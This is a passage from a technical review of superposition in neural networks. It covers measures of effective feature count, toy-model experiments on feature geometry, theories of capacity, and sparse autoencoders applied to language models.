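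They validated the measure on 100 small networks that each pass 20 known features through five neurons. The features ranged from almost always active to active once in a thousand inputs. Values of ψ from SAEs with 40 latents correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights. A simpler measure, based on the size of the weights, failed when applied to the SAEs, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 where 1 to 4 were expected. The test supports using ψ to rank these networks. It doesn't check ψ against the number of features a decoder can recover, because the reference values also come from a formula applied to the weights.

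Bereska and colleagues describe most of their further results as preliminary. The clearest comes from transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, some trained and some compiled directly from a program. The compiled network for reversal uses 45 dimensions, but its F was only about 12. When the researchers forced the activations into fewer dimensions, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1 but no higher. With still fewer dimensions, F fell as well, and the networks eventually failed at the task. ψ probably stopped at 1 because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so interference would do too much damage.

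Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced F by up to half, with the sharpest drops in narrow networks. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because each feature has to be spread over several neurons to remain available when some are switched off. Bereska and colleagues suggest that this redundancy leaves capacity for fewer features, in which case dropout could increase polysemanticity while reducing superposition.

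F also fell sharply when a network learning to add numbers modulo 53 went from memorizing examples to solving new ones, a transition known as *grokking*. During training, F had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a model's complexity. But this comes from a single training run, whose successive checkpoints are not independent evidence.

The only language model Bereska and colleagues measured was Pythia-70M, a small model with 70 million parameters and a width of 512. F was highest in the MLP layers, which process each position separately, and lowest in the attention layers. It rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and rose again before a final drop, a pattern they compare to those found in the intrinsic dimension of activations. The size of the main result is unclear because the paper gives two values of F for the same early MLP layer, where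 21,000 latents were active at some point. The text gives 5,600, or 11 per neuron, and a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 per neuron.

### Adversarial training

Elhage and colleagues proposed that superposition makes networks vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. Many small changes along overlapping directions could add up to a large error in one feature. If so, training a network to resist adversarial examples should reduce superposition.

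Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise or lower the number of effective features, F. In image classifiers with two classes, it raised F to as much as double, while with ten classes it lowered F by up to 60 per cent. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost effective features, while those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. They conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features to networks with spare capacity and prunes features from those without it. This account doesn't explain why mild adversarial training sometimes raised F while stronger training lowered it.

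Shi and colleagues contrast these results with those of Gorton and Lewis (2025), who argue that superposition may be a main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced a different measure of features per dimension in their small networks. They also found that, at the same sparsity, SAEs reconstruct the activations of more robust ResNet-18 models more accurately. This complicates comparisons of F before and after adversarial training, because F depends on how well the SAE fits the activations, and the fit may change even if the SAE settings stay the same.

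### Does Shannon's theorem count neurons?

Shannon's source coding theorem is about messages, though Bereska and colleagues cite it for their claim that F is the smallest number of neurons that can carry the features without interference. If a source emits symbol i with probability pᵢ, no lossless code can use fewer than H(p) bits per symbol on average (with H in base 2), and some codes come arbitrarily close to this limit. F is then the number of equally likely symbols with the same entropy. Ecologists use the same formula for the effective number of species in a habitat.

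Naming one of 5,600 equally likely symbols takes 12.5 bits, which a single neuron with 5,600 distinguishable levels could carry. We need 5,600 neurons only if we also require each feature to have its own direction at right angles to all the others. The theorem doesn't include this requirement, and once we add it, the features' shares of the total strength no longer matter. Suppose five features lie in a plane. Their directions must overlap, however rarely some of the features are active. But if one feature has 90 per cent of the total strength and the other four have 2.5 per cent each, F is 1.59 and ψ is 0.79, which means no superposition by the paper's interpretation.

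The claim is partly correct. F can't exceed the number of latents in use, so if F is greater than m (ψ above 1), the SAE uses more latents than there are dimensions, and their directions must overlap. But they can also overlap when ψ is below 1, so for the sorting and reversal networks, the failure at narrow widths is better evidence against superposition than the value of ψ.

F also doesn't depend on which features occur together. If the million features of the running example have equal shares, F is a million and ψ is 244, whether one feature is active at a time or 5,000 are. Yet interference depends heavily on how many features are active at once. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats features as independent, and that F measures an "effective alphabet size" better suited to comparisons than to absolute counts.

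Latents can overlap even when features do not. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two perpendicular features, A and B. An SAE could have one latent for "A without B", one for "B without A" and one for "both". If the three have equal shares, ψ is 1.5, although the two features don't overlap. Bereska and colleagues use the same weights for encoding and decoding in the SAEs they train themselves, which rules out this exact arrangement but not every kind of splitting.

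Their own test of larger dictionaries shows that F depends heavily on the SAE's settings. They used a 64-neuron network trained on a task with a limited number of meaningful features, and varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the layer's width. With a moderate penalty on activity, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty a tenth as strong, F kept growing, and with a very strong one the SAE suppressed features altogether. Someone who doesn't know the features beforehand can't easily tell which setting gives the right count.

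### The shortest description of an activation

An earlier approach counts actual bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine using an SAE to send activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then for each activation only which latents are active and how strongly. If L₀ of the D latents are active, and each strength takes B bits, the message for one activation needs at most about

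L₀(B + log₂ D) bits

For a published SAE on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 65 of 25,000 latents were active on a typical token. Identifying the active latents and sending their strengths at 7 bits each takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the layer's 768 numbers directly at the same precision. This comparison overstates the SAE's advantage, because the SAE accounts for only 93 per cent of the variance. Still, the network's own code seems to use fewer dimensions but more bits than the SAE's.

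The full description length also includes the decoder, but the decoder's size doesn't grow with the number of activations, so it matters little for a large dataset. With a million latents in 4,096 dimensions, the decoder contains about 4 billion numbers. If 50 latents are active and every number takes 7 bits, encoding an activation this way saves about 27,000 bits, so the total savings exceed the size of the decoder after about a million activations.

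Counting bits also discourages dictionaries that are too large. At the extreme, an SAE could have a separate latent for every possible activation and use only one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits per token for GPT-2. Their formula gives about 2,006, so they seem to have multiplied the index bits by the 7 bits for the strength instead of adding them. Both figures are above 1,405, so their conclusion still holds. On images of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. Sparser SAEs of equal accuracy had latents close to whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

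The same principle applies to deciding when to split features, as in the example with A and B. Suppose each is present on 10 per cent of inputs, independently, and the code describes each latent separately. Two latents require 0.938 bits per input and the three-way split requires 0.954, so splitting is worse by this measure, even though it lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19. If A and B instead occur together on 9 per cent of inputs, the split requires only 0.598 bits and is better.

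A short description is not necessarily interpretable. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) therefore adds a third quantity to rate and distortion. This quantity, polysemanticity, measures how far each latent's direction is from the nearest single concept. The paper defines rate as the average number of active latents rather than a number of bits.

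The table shows how the measures respond to changes in the running example, assuming an SAE has found exactly the d features and each has an equal share.

| Measure | d = 1,000,000, k = 50 | d = 1,000,000, k = 1 | d = 1,000, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits to name the active features | 782 | 20 | 282 |
| Description length with 7-bit strengths (Ayonrinde and colleagues) | 1,347 | 27 | 848 |
| Rate, in active latents (Mencattini and colleagues) | 50 | 1 | 50 |
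| Effective features F (Bereska and colleagues) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Mencattini and colleagues prove that requiring purer latents can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion, and sometimes makes it worse. For example, an SAE with only two latents might have to represent three concepts, i, j and k. If one latent represents k, the other can represent j alone, in which case the SAE always misses i, or it can represent i and j together. The joint latent gives the lower error if j occurs with i more often than without it. If i is present in 8 of 100 inputs, j in 10 and both in 6, the latent for j alone leads to errors on the 8 inputs that contain i, while the joint latent leads to errors on the 6 that contain just one of the two.

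The concepts in this analysis are all perpendicular, so the layer has no superposition. The mixed latent arises only because the SAE has too few latents and the concepts occur together. Mixed latents in an SAE are therefore weak evidence that the network's own features overlap.

The concepts in a real language model are unknown, so Mencattini and colleagues couldn't measure the purity of latents directly. They instead checked whether nine existing SAE metrics show the predicted trade-off in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma model. None clearly did. A popular metric, in which a language model judges explanations of latents, ordered 89 per cent of the relevant pairs of SAEs the wrong way round, where chance would give 50 per cent. But the theorem compares the best possible SAE under each budget, while the test compares trained SAEs that may fall short of the best, so even a perfect measure of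 purity could fail the test.

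## Controlled experiments: small networks whose features are known

Even if a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, training may not lead it to do so. Researchers test whether it does by training small networks on artificial data. They choose the features in that data, so they can look up the direction that represents each one in the network.

### The 2022 model

Most of these experiments are variations on a model from Elhage and colleagues. Its input x is a list of d feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore active with probability p = 1 − S.

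The network multiplies x by a matrix W with m rows and d columns, where m is smaller than d. This gives the activation vector h = Wx. Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction. The network then tries to rebuild the input from h:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wᵀh lists the inner products of h with the feature directions, and b is a list of constants called the bias. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average of

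loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ is a fixed weight that makes errors on some features cost more than errors on others.

The bias helps remove interference. In the pentagon from the first section, an active feature with value 1 gives each of its neighbours a false reading of 0.31. A negative bias can cancel that reading, but it also lowers the reading of the active feature, so the network has to lengthen the directions to compensate. A network that removed the false reading completely and still output 1 for a value of 1 would output 0.28 for a value of 0.5. The trained networks use only a slight negative bias.

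In the first experiment, the network passed 20 features through five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. A control network without the ReLU stored the five most important features and dropped the rest, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, and the less important ones began to share dimensions first. They initially did so in *antipodal pairs*, with one feature's direction exactly opposite the other's. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave much the same results.

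Sparsity determines which inputs contribute most to the loss. If features are very rare, nearly every nonempty input has just one active feature. Negative interference on such an input adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU removes it. Without a ReLU, negative interference increases the loss as much as positive interference does, and Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network never lowers its loss by storing more independent features than it has dimensions.

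These results show that superposition can be the best solution to a task and that ordinary training can find it. They also depend on the experimenters' choices. The network receives its features ready-made, from a distribution chosen in advance, and is trained only to reproduce them. A language model receives text and learns to predict tokens, which may not require it to preserve every feature it could extract.

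### Dropping a feature or sharing a dimension

The network can drop a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or store it in superposition. Elhage and colleagues mapped when each happens, using two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the sparsity of both.

We can work out where the best solution changes if we leave out the bias. An active feature's squared value averages 1/3, so dropping the second feature costs pI/3 and dropping the first costs p/3. If the network instead shares the dimension, as in the earlier example with h = f₁ − f₂, errors occur only when both features are active. Each feature's error is then the smaller of the two values, and its square averages 1/6. The total cost is p²(1 + I)/6, which is less than the cost of dropping the second feature when

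p < 2I/(1 + I)

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better once each feature is active on less than 18 per cent of inputs.

At that point the two solutions have the same loss but different weights, (1, 0) and (1, −1), so the best weights jump from one to the other. The lowest achievable loss changes continuously, but its slope jumps, which physicists call a *first-order phase change*. The trained networks showed similarly sharp boundaries. For each combination of importance and sparsity, the researchers trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others.

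Tom McGrath found another possibility in a comment published with the paper, which Shi and colleagues describe. When both features are important and often active, the network can give them the same direction, with weights of about 0.71 each. It then outputs the average of their values for both. If the features are equally important, this gives a lower loss than opposite directions once p is above 4/7. The directions overlap completely, but no decoder can separate the features, so this solution does not meet the recovery condition for superposition.

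### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

In networks with more features and dimensions, the features that shared dimensions formed definite geometric shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important and equally sparse features in 30 dimensions. A stored feature's direction vector has a length of about 1 and a dropped feature's has a length of about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the stored features. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature. As the features became sparser, this number stayed at 1/2 over a wide range rather than falling smoothly, because the features were forming antipodal pairs.

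To see what individual features were doing, the researchers defined the *dimensionality* of feature i:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction, ŵᵢ is that direction rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. A feature that overlaps with no others has D = 1.

Take four features whose directions point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each has length 1 and a cosine of −1/3 with each of the other three. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 3 × (1/3)² = 4/3, so D is 3/4. This is also the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. The features in the trained networks clustered at the values for five shapes:

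| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared cosines with the others | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 5/3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees.

Several of these shapes are solutions to the *Thomson problem* of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel each other. If a fixed number of features have directions of length 1 and there is no bias, minimizing the loss on inputs with one active feature is a similar problem of spreading points over a sphere, though with an unusual formula for the repulsion.

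The network has 30 dimensions, but each shape needs at most three. The shapes fit together because each occupies its own subspace, at right angles to the others. Five electrons on an ordinary sphere, for example, settle into a triangle around the equator with one electron at each pole. In the trained networks, the three features in the triangle get 2/3 of a dimension each and the two at the poles get 1/2, because the triangle spans two dimensions and the pair lies along a separate one. Keeping the subspaces small and separate also limits how many features can interfere with any one feature.

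Making one feature different from the rest distorts the shape. One experiment started with five features in a plane, each active 5 per cent of the time, which formed a regular pentagon. When one feature became more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer, until the pentagon abruptly changed into two antipodal pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

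In a network whose features all ended up in pairs, the dimensionality of individual features jumped from one value to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly whenever this happened. Networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to their model. They were more confident that superposition itself would carry over to real networks. The arrangements were also hard to reach with only two dimensions, where the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. The clean pictures therefore show the best solutions found rather than the typical result of a training run.

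### What later theory explains

Adam Scherlis and colleagues studied the same quantity in 2022 under the name *capacity*. Shi and colleagues show that the two formulas are identical and describe the main results. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. The sum equals m only when the directions split into perpendicular blocks, each of which spreads its features evenly over its dimensions. The triangle and the antipodal pair are blocks of this kind.

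Scherlis and colleagues studied when a network should divide a dimension among features, using a simpler model with a quadratic formula in place of the ReLU. Its features are independent, average zero and have the same variance. The important ones receive whole dimensions and the unimportant ones receive none. Those in between can receive fractions only if the features' kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power, and it is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is 1 or −1 with equal probability when active and 0 otherwise, the kurtosis is 1/p, where p is the probability that the feature is active, so it is above 3 when the feature is active less than a third of the time.

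This explains the role of sparsity but not the polytopes. The quadratic model tends to put its superposed features into one large block, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes. The shapes therefore depend on the activation function and the loss as well as the number of features.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use the matrix F = WWᵀ to explain the small shapes. An *eigenspace* of F is a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor, the eigenvalue. Their example has five concepts in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails form an antipodal pair along the remaining axis. F stretches the plane by 3/2 and the axis by 2. When the feature directions have length 1, a feature's dimensionality is 1 divided by the eigenvalue, which gives 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair. Relabelling the features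 rearranges the table of their inner products but leaves F unchanged, so one can find the two groups without knowing which features belong together.

Their main theorem assumes that the dimensionalities add up to exactly m, the network's whole budget. Each feature must then lie within a single eigenspace. The eigenspaces are at right angles, so features in different eigenspaces cannot interfere. The features within each eigenspace form a *tight frame*, an arrangement that covers all directions in that space equally. All the shapes in the table fit this description.

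In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and widths from 16 to 512, the sum came close to m. At narrow widths this is weak evidence about what training does, because 1,024 random directions of length 1 would already give a sum of about 15.8 at width 16. At width 512 they would give only about 342, so a sum near 512 is much better evidence of structure. Ivanov and colleagues also measured how far each feature was confined to one eigenspace, and found that some features spread over several when sparsity was high.

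The eigenspaces don't always identify the shape either. Two perpendicular antipodal pairs have the same eigenvalue, 2, so they share one eigenspace even though the pairs don't interfere with each other. The theory therefore adds a second test, based on the inner products within each group. Most of the theory depends on networks using their whole budget, which the authors verified only in toy models.

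In theoretical work on how much a network gains from superposition, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and leave out the bias. Their features are as likely to be negative as positive, so the sign of the interference doesn't help filter it out. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but shrinks an interference of 0.1 to 0.001.

They measure how much more the best network reduces the loss than one that always outputs zero. Without superposition, the reduction is of order pm. With cubing, more than m³ features, and p below about 1/m³, it is of order pm³. At width 15, superposition therefore multiplies the reduction by roughly 225, ignoring constant factors, for features active on fewer than one input in 3,375. Their experiments at widths 10 and 15, with 6,000 features, followed the predicted pattern for very rare features. For more frequent features,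 the upper and lower bounds are too far apart to determine the size of the gain.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues keep the ReLU but ask only whether the network can tell which features are present. They prove that it usually can if the directions are close to a tight frame with little overlap, the bias is suitable, and the expected number of active features is at most of order m/log d. Trained toy models often have weights like these, with overlaps of similar size and a small negative bias that is about the same for every feature.

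### Features that occur together

In all the results so far, the features are independent. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that tend to be active together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in pictures of animals. When there was room, the networks stored these features at right angles. With less room, they placed them close together, so that the interference was positive. With still less, they kept only the sum of two correlated features. Features that were never active together tended to get opposite directions.

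These arrangements can turn into one another as the sparsity of the features changes. In one experiment, six features formed three pairs, and the two features in a pair were always active on the same inputs, though with unrelated values. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon in the plane, with the members of each pair side by side. When the features were active more often, the members of each pair moved closer together until they shared a single direction.

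When features occur together, interference between their close directions can help the network recover them. Suppose two features always have the same value f, and the network has one dimension. If it gives each feature a weight of 1/√2, the activation is h = √2f. Multiplying h by feature 1's weight gives f, the correct value. Half of this comes from feature 1 and half is interference from feature 2. Opposite directions are the best arrangement for rare independent features, but here they would make the activation always zero, so neither feature could be recovered.

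Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference* and argue that it is common in realistic data. It works whenever the features are correlated enough that a few dimensions capture most of their variation. It also works with smaller weights. A network that relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs directions of length about 1, so its squared weights add up to about d, while a network that relies on correlations needs a total of only about m. Language models usually train with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which favours constructive interference.

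The first test used 12 features with correlations arranged in a circle, so that each feature occurred most often with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network placed the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten, it formed antipodal pairs instead; six dimensions are exactly enough for six pairs. With 12, every feature had its own direction.

They then used real text as input to a network of the same form as the 2022 model. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words of similar kinds, such as verbs, proper names or sports terms, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but became stronger again when the researchers added weight decay.

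The months formed a circle in calendar order. In the text, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and an analysis of the raw word counts produced the same circle without a network. "Christmas" lay near the winter months, so "December" helped the network reconstruct it. When all the months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

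With this kind of storage, the network partly inferred a word such as "Beatles" from its context, which works as long as the usual correlations hold. When "Beatles" or a band member's surname was the only word in the input, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In ordinary text, the reconstruction reached an R² above 0.5, and the other words improved it for 81 per cent of the samples that contained "Beatles". The bias and the ReLU suppressed the false alarms that arose when similar words occurred without the word itself.

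How a word was stored depended on how common it was. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if its R² was at least 0.5. A linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder. Presumably neither decoder could recover the other 5,405. Different groups of words also lost their structure at different widths. As the layer widened, the months became perpendicular to one another while the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve.

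Circles can also appear when nothing in the data is correlated. Networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, arrange the numbers in circles even when every pair of numbers occurs equally often. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something, such as the word "January", is present. A *value-coding* feature records a quantity, such as the sine or cosine of an angle. If a network stores both the sine and the cosine, plotting one against the other shows a circle, even though there are only two features and they need not overlap.

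To test this idea, they trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear probe fitted on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. When they kept only the directions that encode coordinates, the network still answered 93 per cent of test questions correctly, compared with 98 per cent before. When they removed only those directions, accuracy fell to 22 per cent.

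A circle of months in a language model could therefore be a product of superposition that reflects which months occur together in text, or a plot of two stored quantities that the model uses to calculate with dates. Comparing the shape with the correlations in the data can help distinguish these explanations, but both may apply at once because months are correlated in text and also useful for calculation.

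### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

In the models above, features share dimensions because there are more features than dimensions. Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when the layer has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe how this happens. Before training, the weights are random, so a neuron may happen to respond slightly to two unrelated features. Training can strengthen both responses. If training also rewards sparse activations, or if the hidden layer is noisy, each feature tends to concentrate on one neuron, and the two features may stay on the same one.

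Such coincidences can occur even when neurons far outnumber features. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron, because there are 4,950 possible pairs and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore can't show that a layer is short of space. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models, but it remains unclear how much of the polysemanticity in large networks it explains.

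### Computing with shared neurons

A network that reproduces a list of features only has to store them, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which could be positive or negative. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution. With 100 features of declining importance and only 40 neurons, each neuron handled a single feature when features were frequently active. When features were rarely active, they shared neurons, and the network approximated more absolute values than it had neurons.

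The sharing was often lopsided. In a typical example, a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and sends its activation to the output for A with weight ½ and to the output for B with weight 2. If B is −1, the activation is ½, which gives the correct value of 1 for B and an error of ¼ for A. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which gives the correct value of 1 for A but an error of 4 for B. A second neuron then pushes the output for B below zero, and the final ReLU removes the error.

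In 2025 Braun and colleagues seemed to show the same ability on another task. They trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features, and compared it with a simple solution that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower loss, and they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Follow-up studies disputed what the network had learned, and Shi and colleagues review the exchange.

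The network also had a *residual connection*, which carries the input past the neurons to the output, and a fixed random embedding that made the features overlap slightly. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that these two parts made the task equivalent to training the neurons alone to output ReLU(f) + Mf, where f is the list of features and the matrix M comes from the overlaps in the embedding. The network could therefore lower its loss by fitting the linear term Mf, without computing any extra ReLUs.

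When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the simple solution disappeared, even when they started from a network that had already learned the original task. The advantage was largest at a moderate amount of mixing. These curves come from single training runs, and a hand-built network reproduced their general shape but did not match the trained network's loss. The experiments are strong evidence that the linear term was responsible for the advantage, but they don't fully explain how the network used it.

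Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and trained on the ReLU task alone. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the 100 features and dropped the rest. When they raised the exponent of the loss above 2, the network spread the error almost evenly over all 100.

The exponent determines whether a few large errors are worse than many moderate ones. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on 50 features and none on the other 50, or an error of 0.75 on all 100. The squared errors add up to 50 in the first case and about 56 in the second, so ignoring half of the features is better. With fourth powers, the totals are 50 and about 32, so representing all the features imperfectly is better.

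In the network trained on fourth powers, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To test this account, the researchers moved the activation pattern of one feature to the neurons assigned to another, and the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. They also replaced the learned weights with a scheme that has three adjustable numbers, and the loss was only 13 per cent higher than the trained network's. A network with random weights had 56 times the trained network's loss.

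This is good evidence that a network can learn to compute more functions than it has neurons, although its outputs rose by only about 0.81 for each unit they should have risen. Training on the same task with squared error produced no sharing, whereas squared error was enough for superposition in the 2022 storage model. Whether a real network computes in superposition may therefore depend on how its training penalizes large errors. None of these experiments used the loss that language models train on.

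## Learned dictionaries: do trained models hold more features than dimensions?

Researchers choose the features in a small experimental network, but they know very few of a trained language model's features in advance. The main exception is the vocabulary. The output layer has one vector for every token, and anyone with access to the weights can check how much these vectors overlap.

### Tokens in the output layer

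To predict the next token, a language model takes the inner product of its final activation vector with each token's vector, and a higher result makes that token more probable. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, while the activation vector has at most a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the token vectors in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with up to about 70 billion parameters.

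They wanted to explain why larger models have a lower loss, so they started with a toy model much like that of Elhage and colleagues. In the main version, the i-th most common feature is active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α makes rare features rarer. By changing the weight decay, they could train the same network into either of two regimes. In *weak superposition*, it stores only the most common features, about as many as it has dimensions, and ignores the rest. In *strong superposition*, it gives every feature a direction, and the directions overlap.

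Loss depends on width differently in the two regimes. In weak superposition the error comes from the ignored features, so it depends on how common they are, and for α above 1 it falls with the width m as 1/m^(α−1). In strong superposition the error comes mostly from interference, which is proportional to the squared overlap between directions. When the directions spread evenly, squared overlaps average about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. In toy models with 10,240 features, the loss fell as a power of 1/m, with exponents between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different frequency distributions. With α above 1.5 the loss fell faster than 1/m.

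In the language models, no token's vector had shrunk to zero. Since tokens far outnumber dimensions, Liu and colleagues concluded that the output layers are in strong superposition. They also found that token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent α close to 1, where weak and strong superposition are easy to tell apart. With 50,000 tokens and α equal to 1, widening a layer from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would lower the loss by about 18 per cent in weak superposition and by 50 per cent in strong.

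They measured the loss of each model on four collections of text and fitted the formula

loss = C/mᵃ + constant

with a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection, to allow for the uncertainty in language that no model can remove. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models they combined two published relationships. The loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52, so the exponent for width is the product, 0.88 ± 0.06.

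Both exponents are close to the predicted 1, but superposition isn't the only possible reason. Wider models are usually deeper too, and the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues argue that in well-proportioned models, the part of the loss due to depth should fall at a similar rate to the part due to width. They mention a rival theory that derives 1/m from averaging many noisy copies of the same computation, but think it applies mainly to models with capacity to spare. Shi and colleagues accept the measurements as support for one interpretation of the output layer, but not as proof of what drives the loss in the whole network.

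The overlaps are weaker evidence than the losses. The average squared overlap roughly followed 1/m, but the data were so noisy that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line. Random directions would also give an average of 1/m, so the result can't show that training arranged the tokens any differently from chance.

A more basic reason not to generalize from tokens to abstract features is that the designers fix the vocabulary and the width before training, so some token vectors have to overlap unless training shrinks most of them to zero. Tokens are also the easiest items to store with overlapping vectors, because only one token comes next. An abstract feature such as "this text is sarcastic" has no vector reserved for it. The network has to develop one during training, and it may need to read that feature while dozens of others are active. The superposition hypothesis is mainly about such features.

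### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for such features without a list of what they might be. For an activation vector h, it first computes a list of latents z, and then uses them to build an approximation ĥ of the same vector:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The matrix U has one row for each latent, which determines when that latent is active. The matrix D has one column for each latent, which is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. These columns have length 1 and are the SAE's estimates of the network's feature directions. The vectors b and c are constants. Training adjusts all four to minimize the average of

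loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. (People call the first step of an SAE its encoder and the second its decoder. In the terms used for superposition, the first step does the decoding, since it recovers feature values from an activation.)

The penalty makes latent values too small even when the directions are right. Suppose a feature has the value 1 and the SAE has found its exact direction. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the latent has the value 0.9, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. Several later designs avoid this. A *TopK* SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the largest latents on each input, such as the top 32. *BatchTopK* fixes the average number of latents per input across a batch, so complicated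 inputs can use more latents than simple ones.

### From small models to millions of latents

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using SAEs to take features out of superposition, and tested them on artificial data with known features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) applied the method to language models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed study of a one-layer transformer that same year. Both groups used dictionaries with more latents than the activations had dimensions, and found that people could interpret many of the latents by reading the texts that activated them.

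Reading examples by hand became impractical as dictionaries grew, so researchers turned to *automated interpretability*. A language model reads some texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other texts, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's score.

By 2024 the dictionaries had millions of latents. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million on activations from GPT-4. Very wide SAEs had tended to contain many "dead" latents, which were never active and made up as much as 90 per cent of the total. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7 per cent, partly by training the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. At Anthropic, Adly Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million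 were live. Google released Gemma Scope, more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took over a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3.

In SAEBench (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs. The latents scored higher than single neurons and principal components, two older ways of dividing up an activation, on both automated interpretability and detecting named concepts.

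Twelve million live latents far outnumber the dimensions of any language model's layers. If each latent were a separate feature of the network, the network would hold more features than dimensions.

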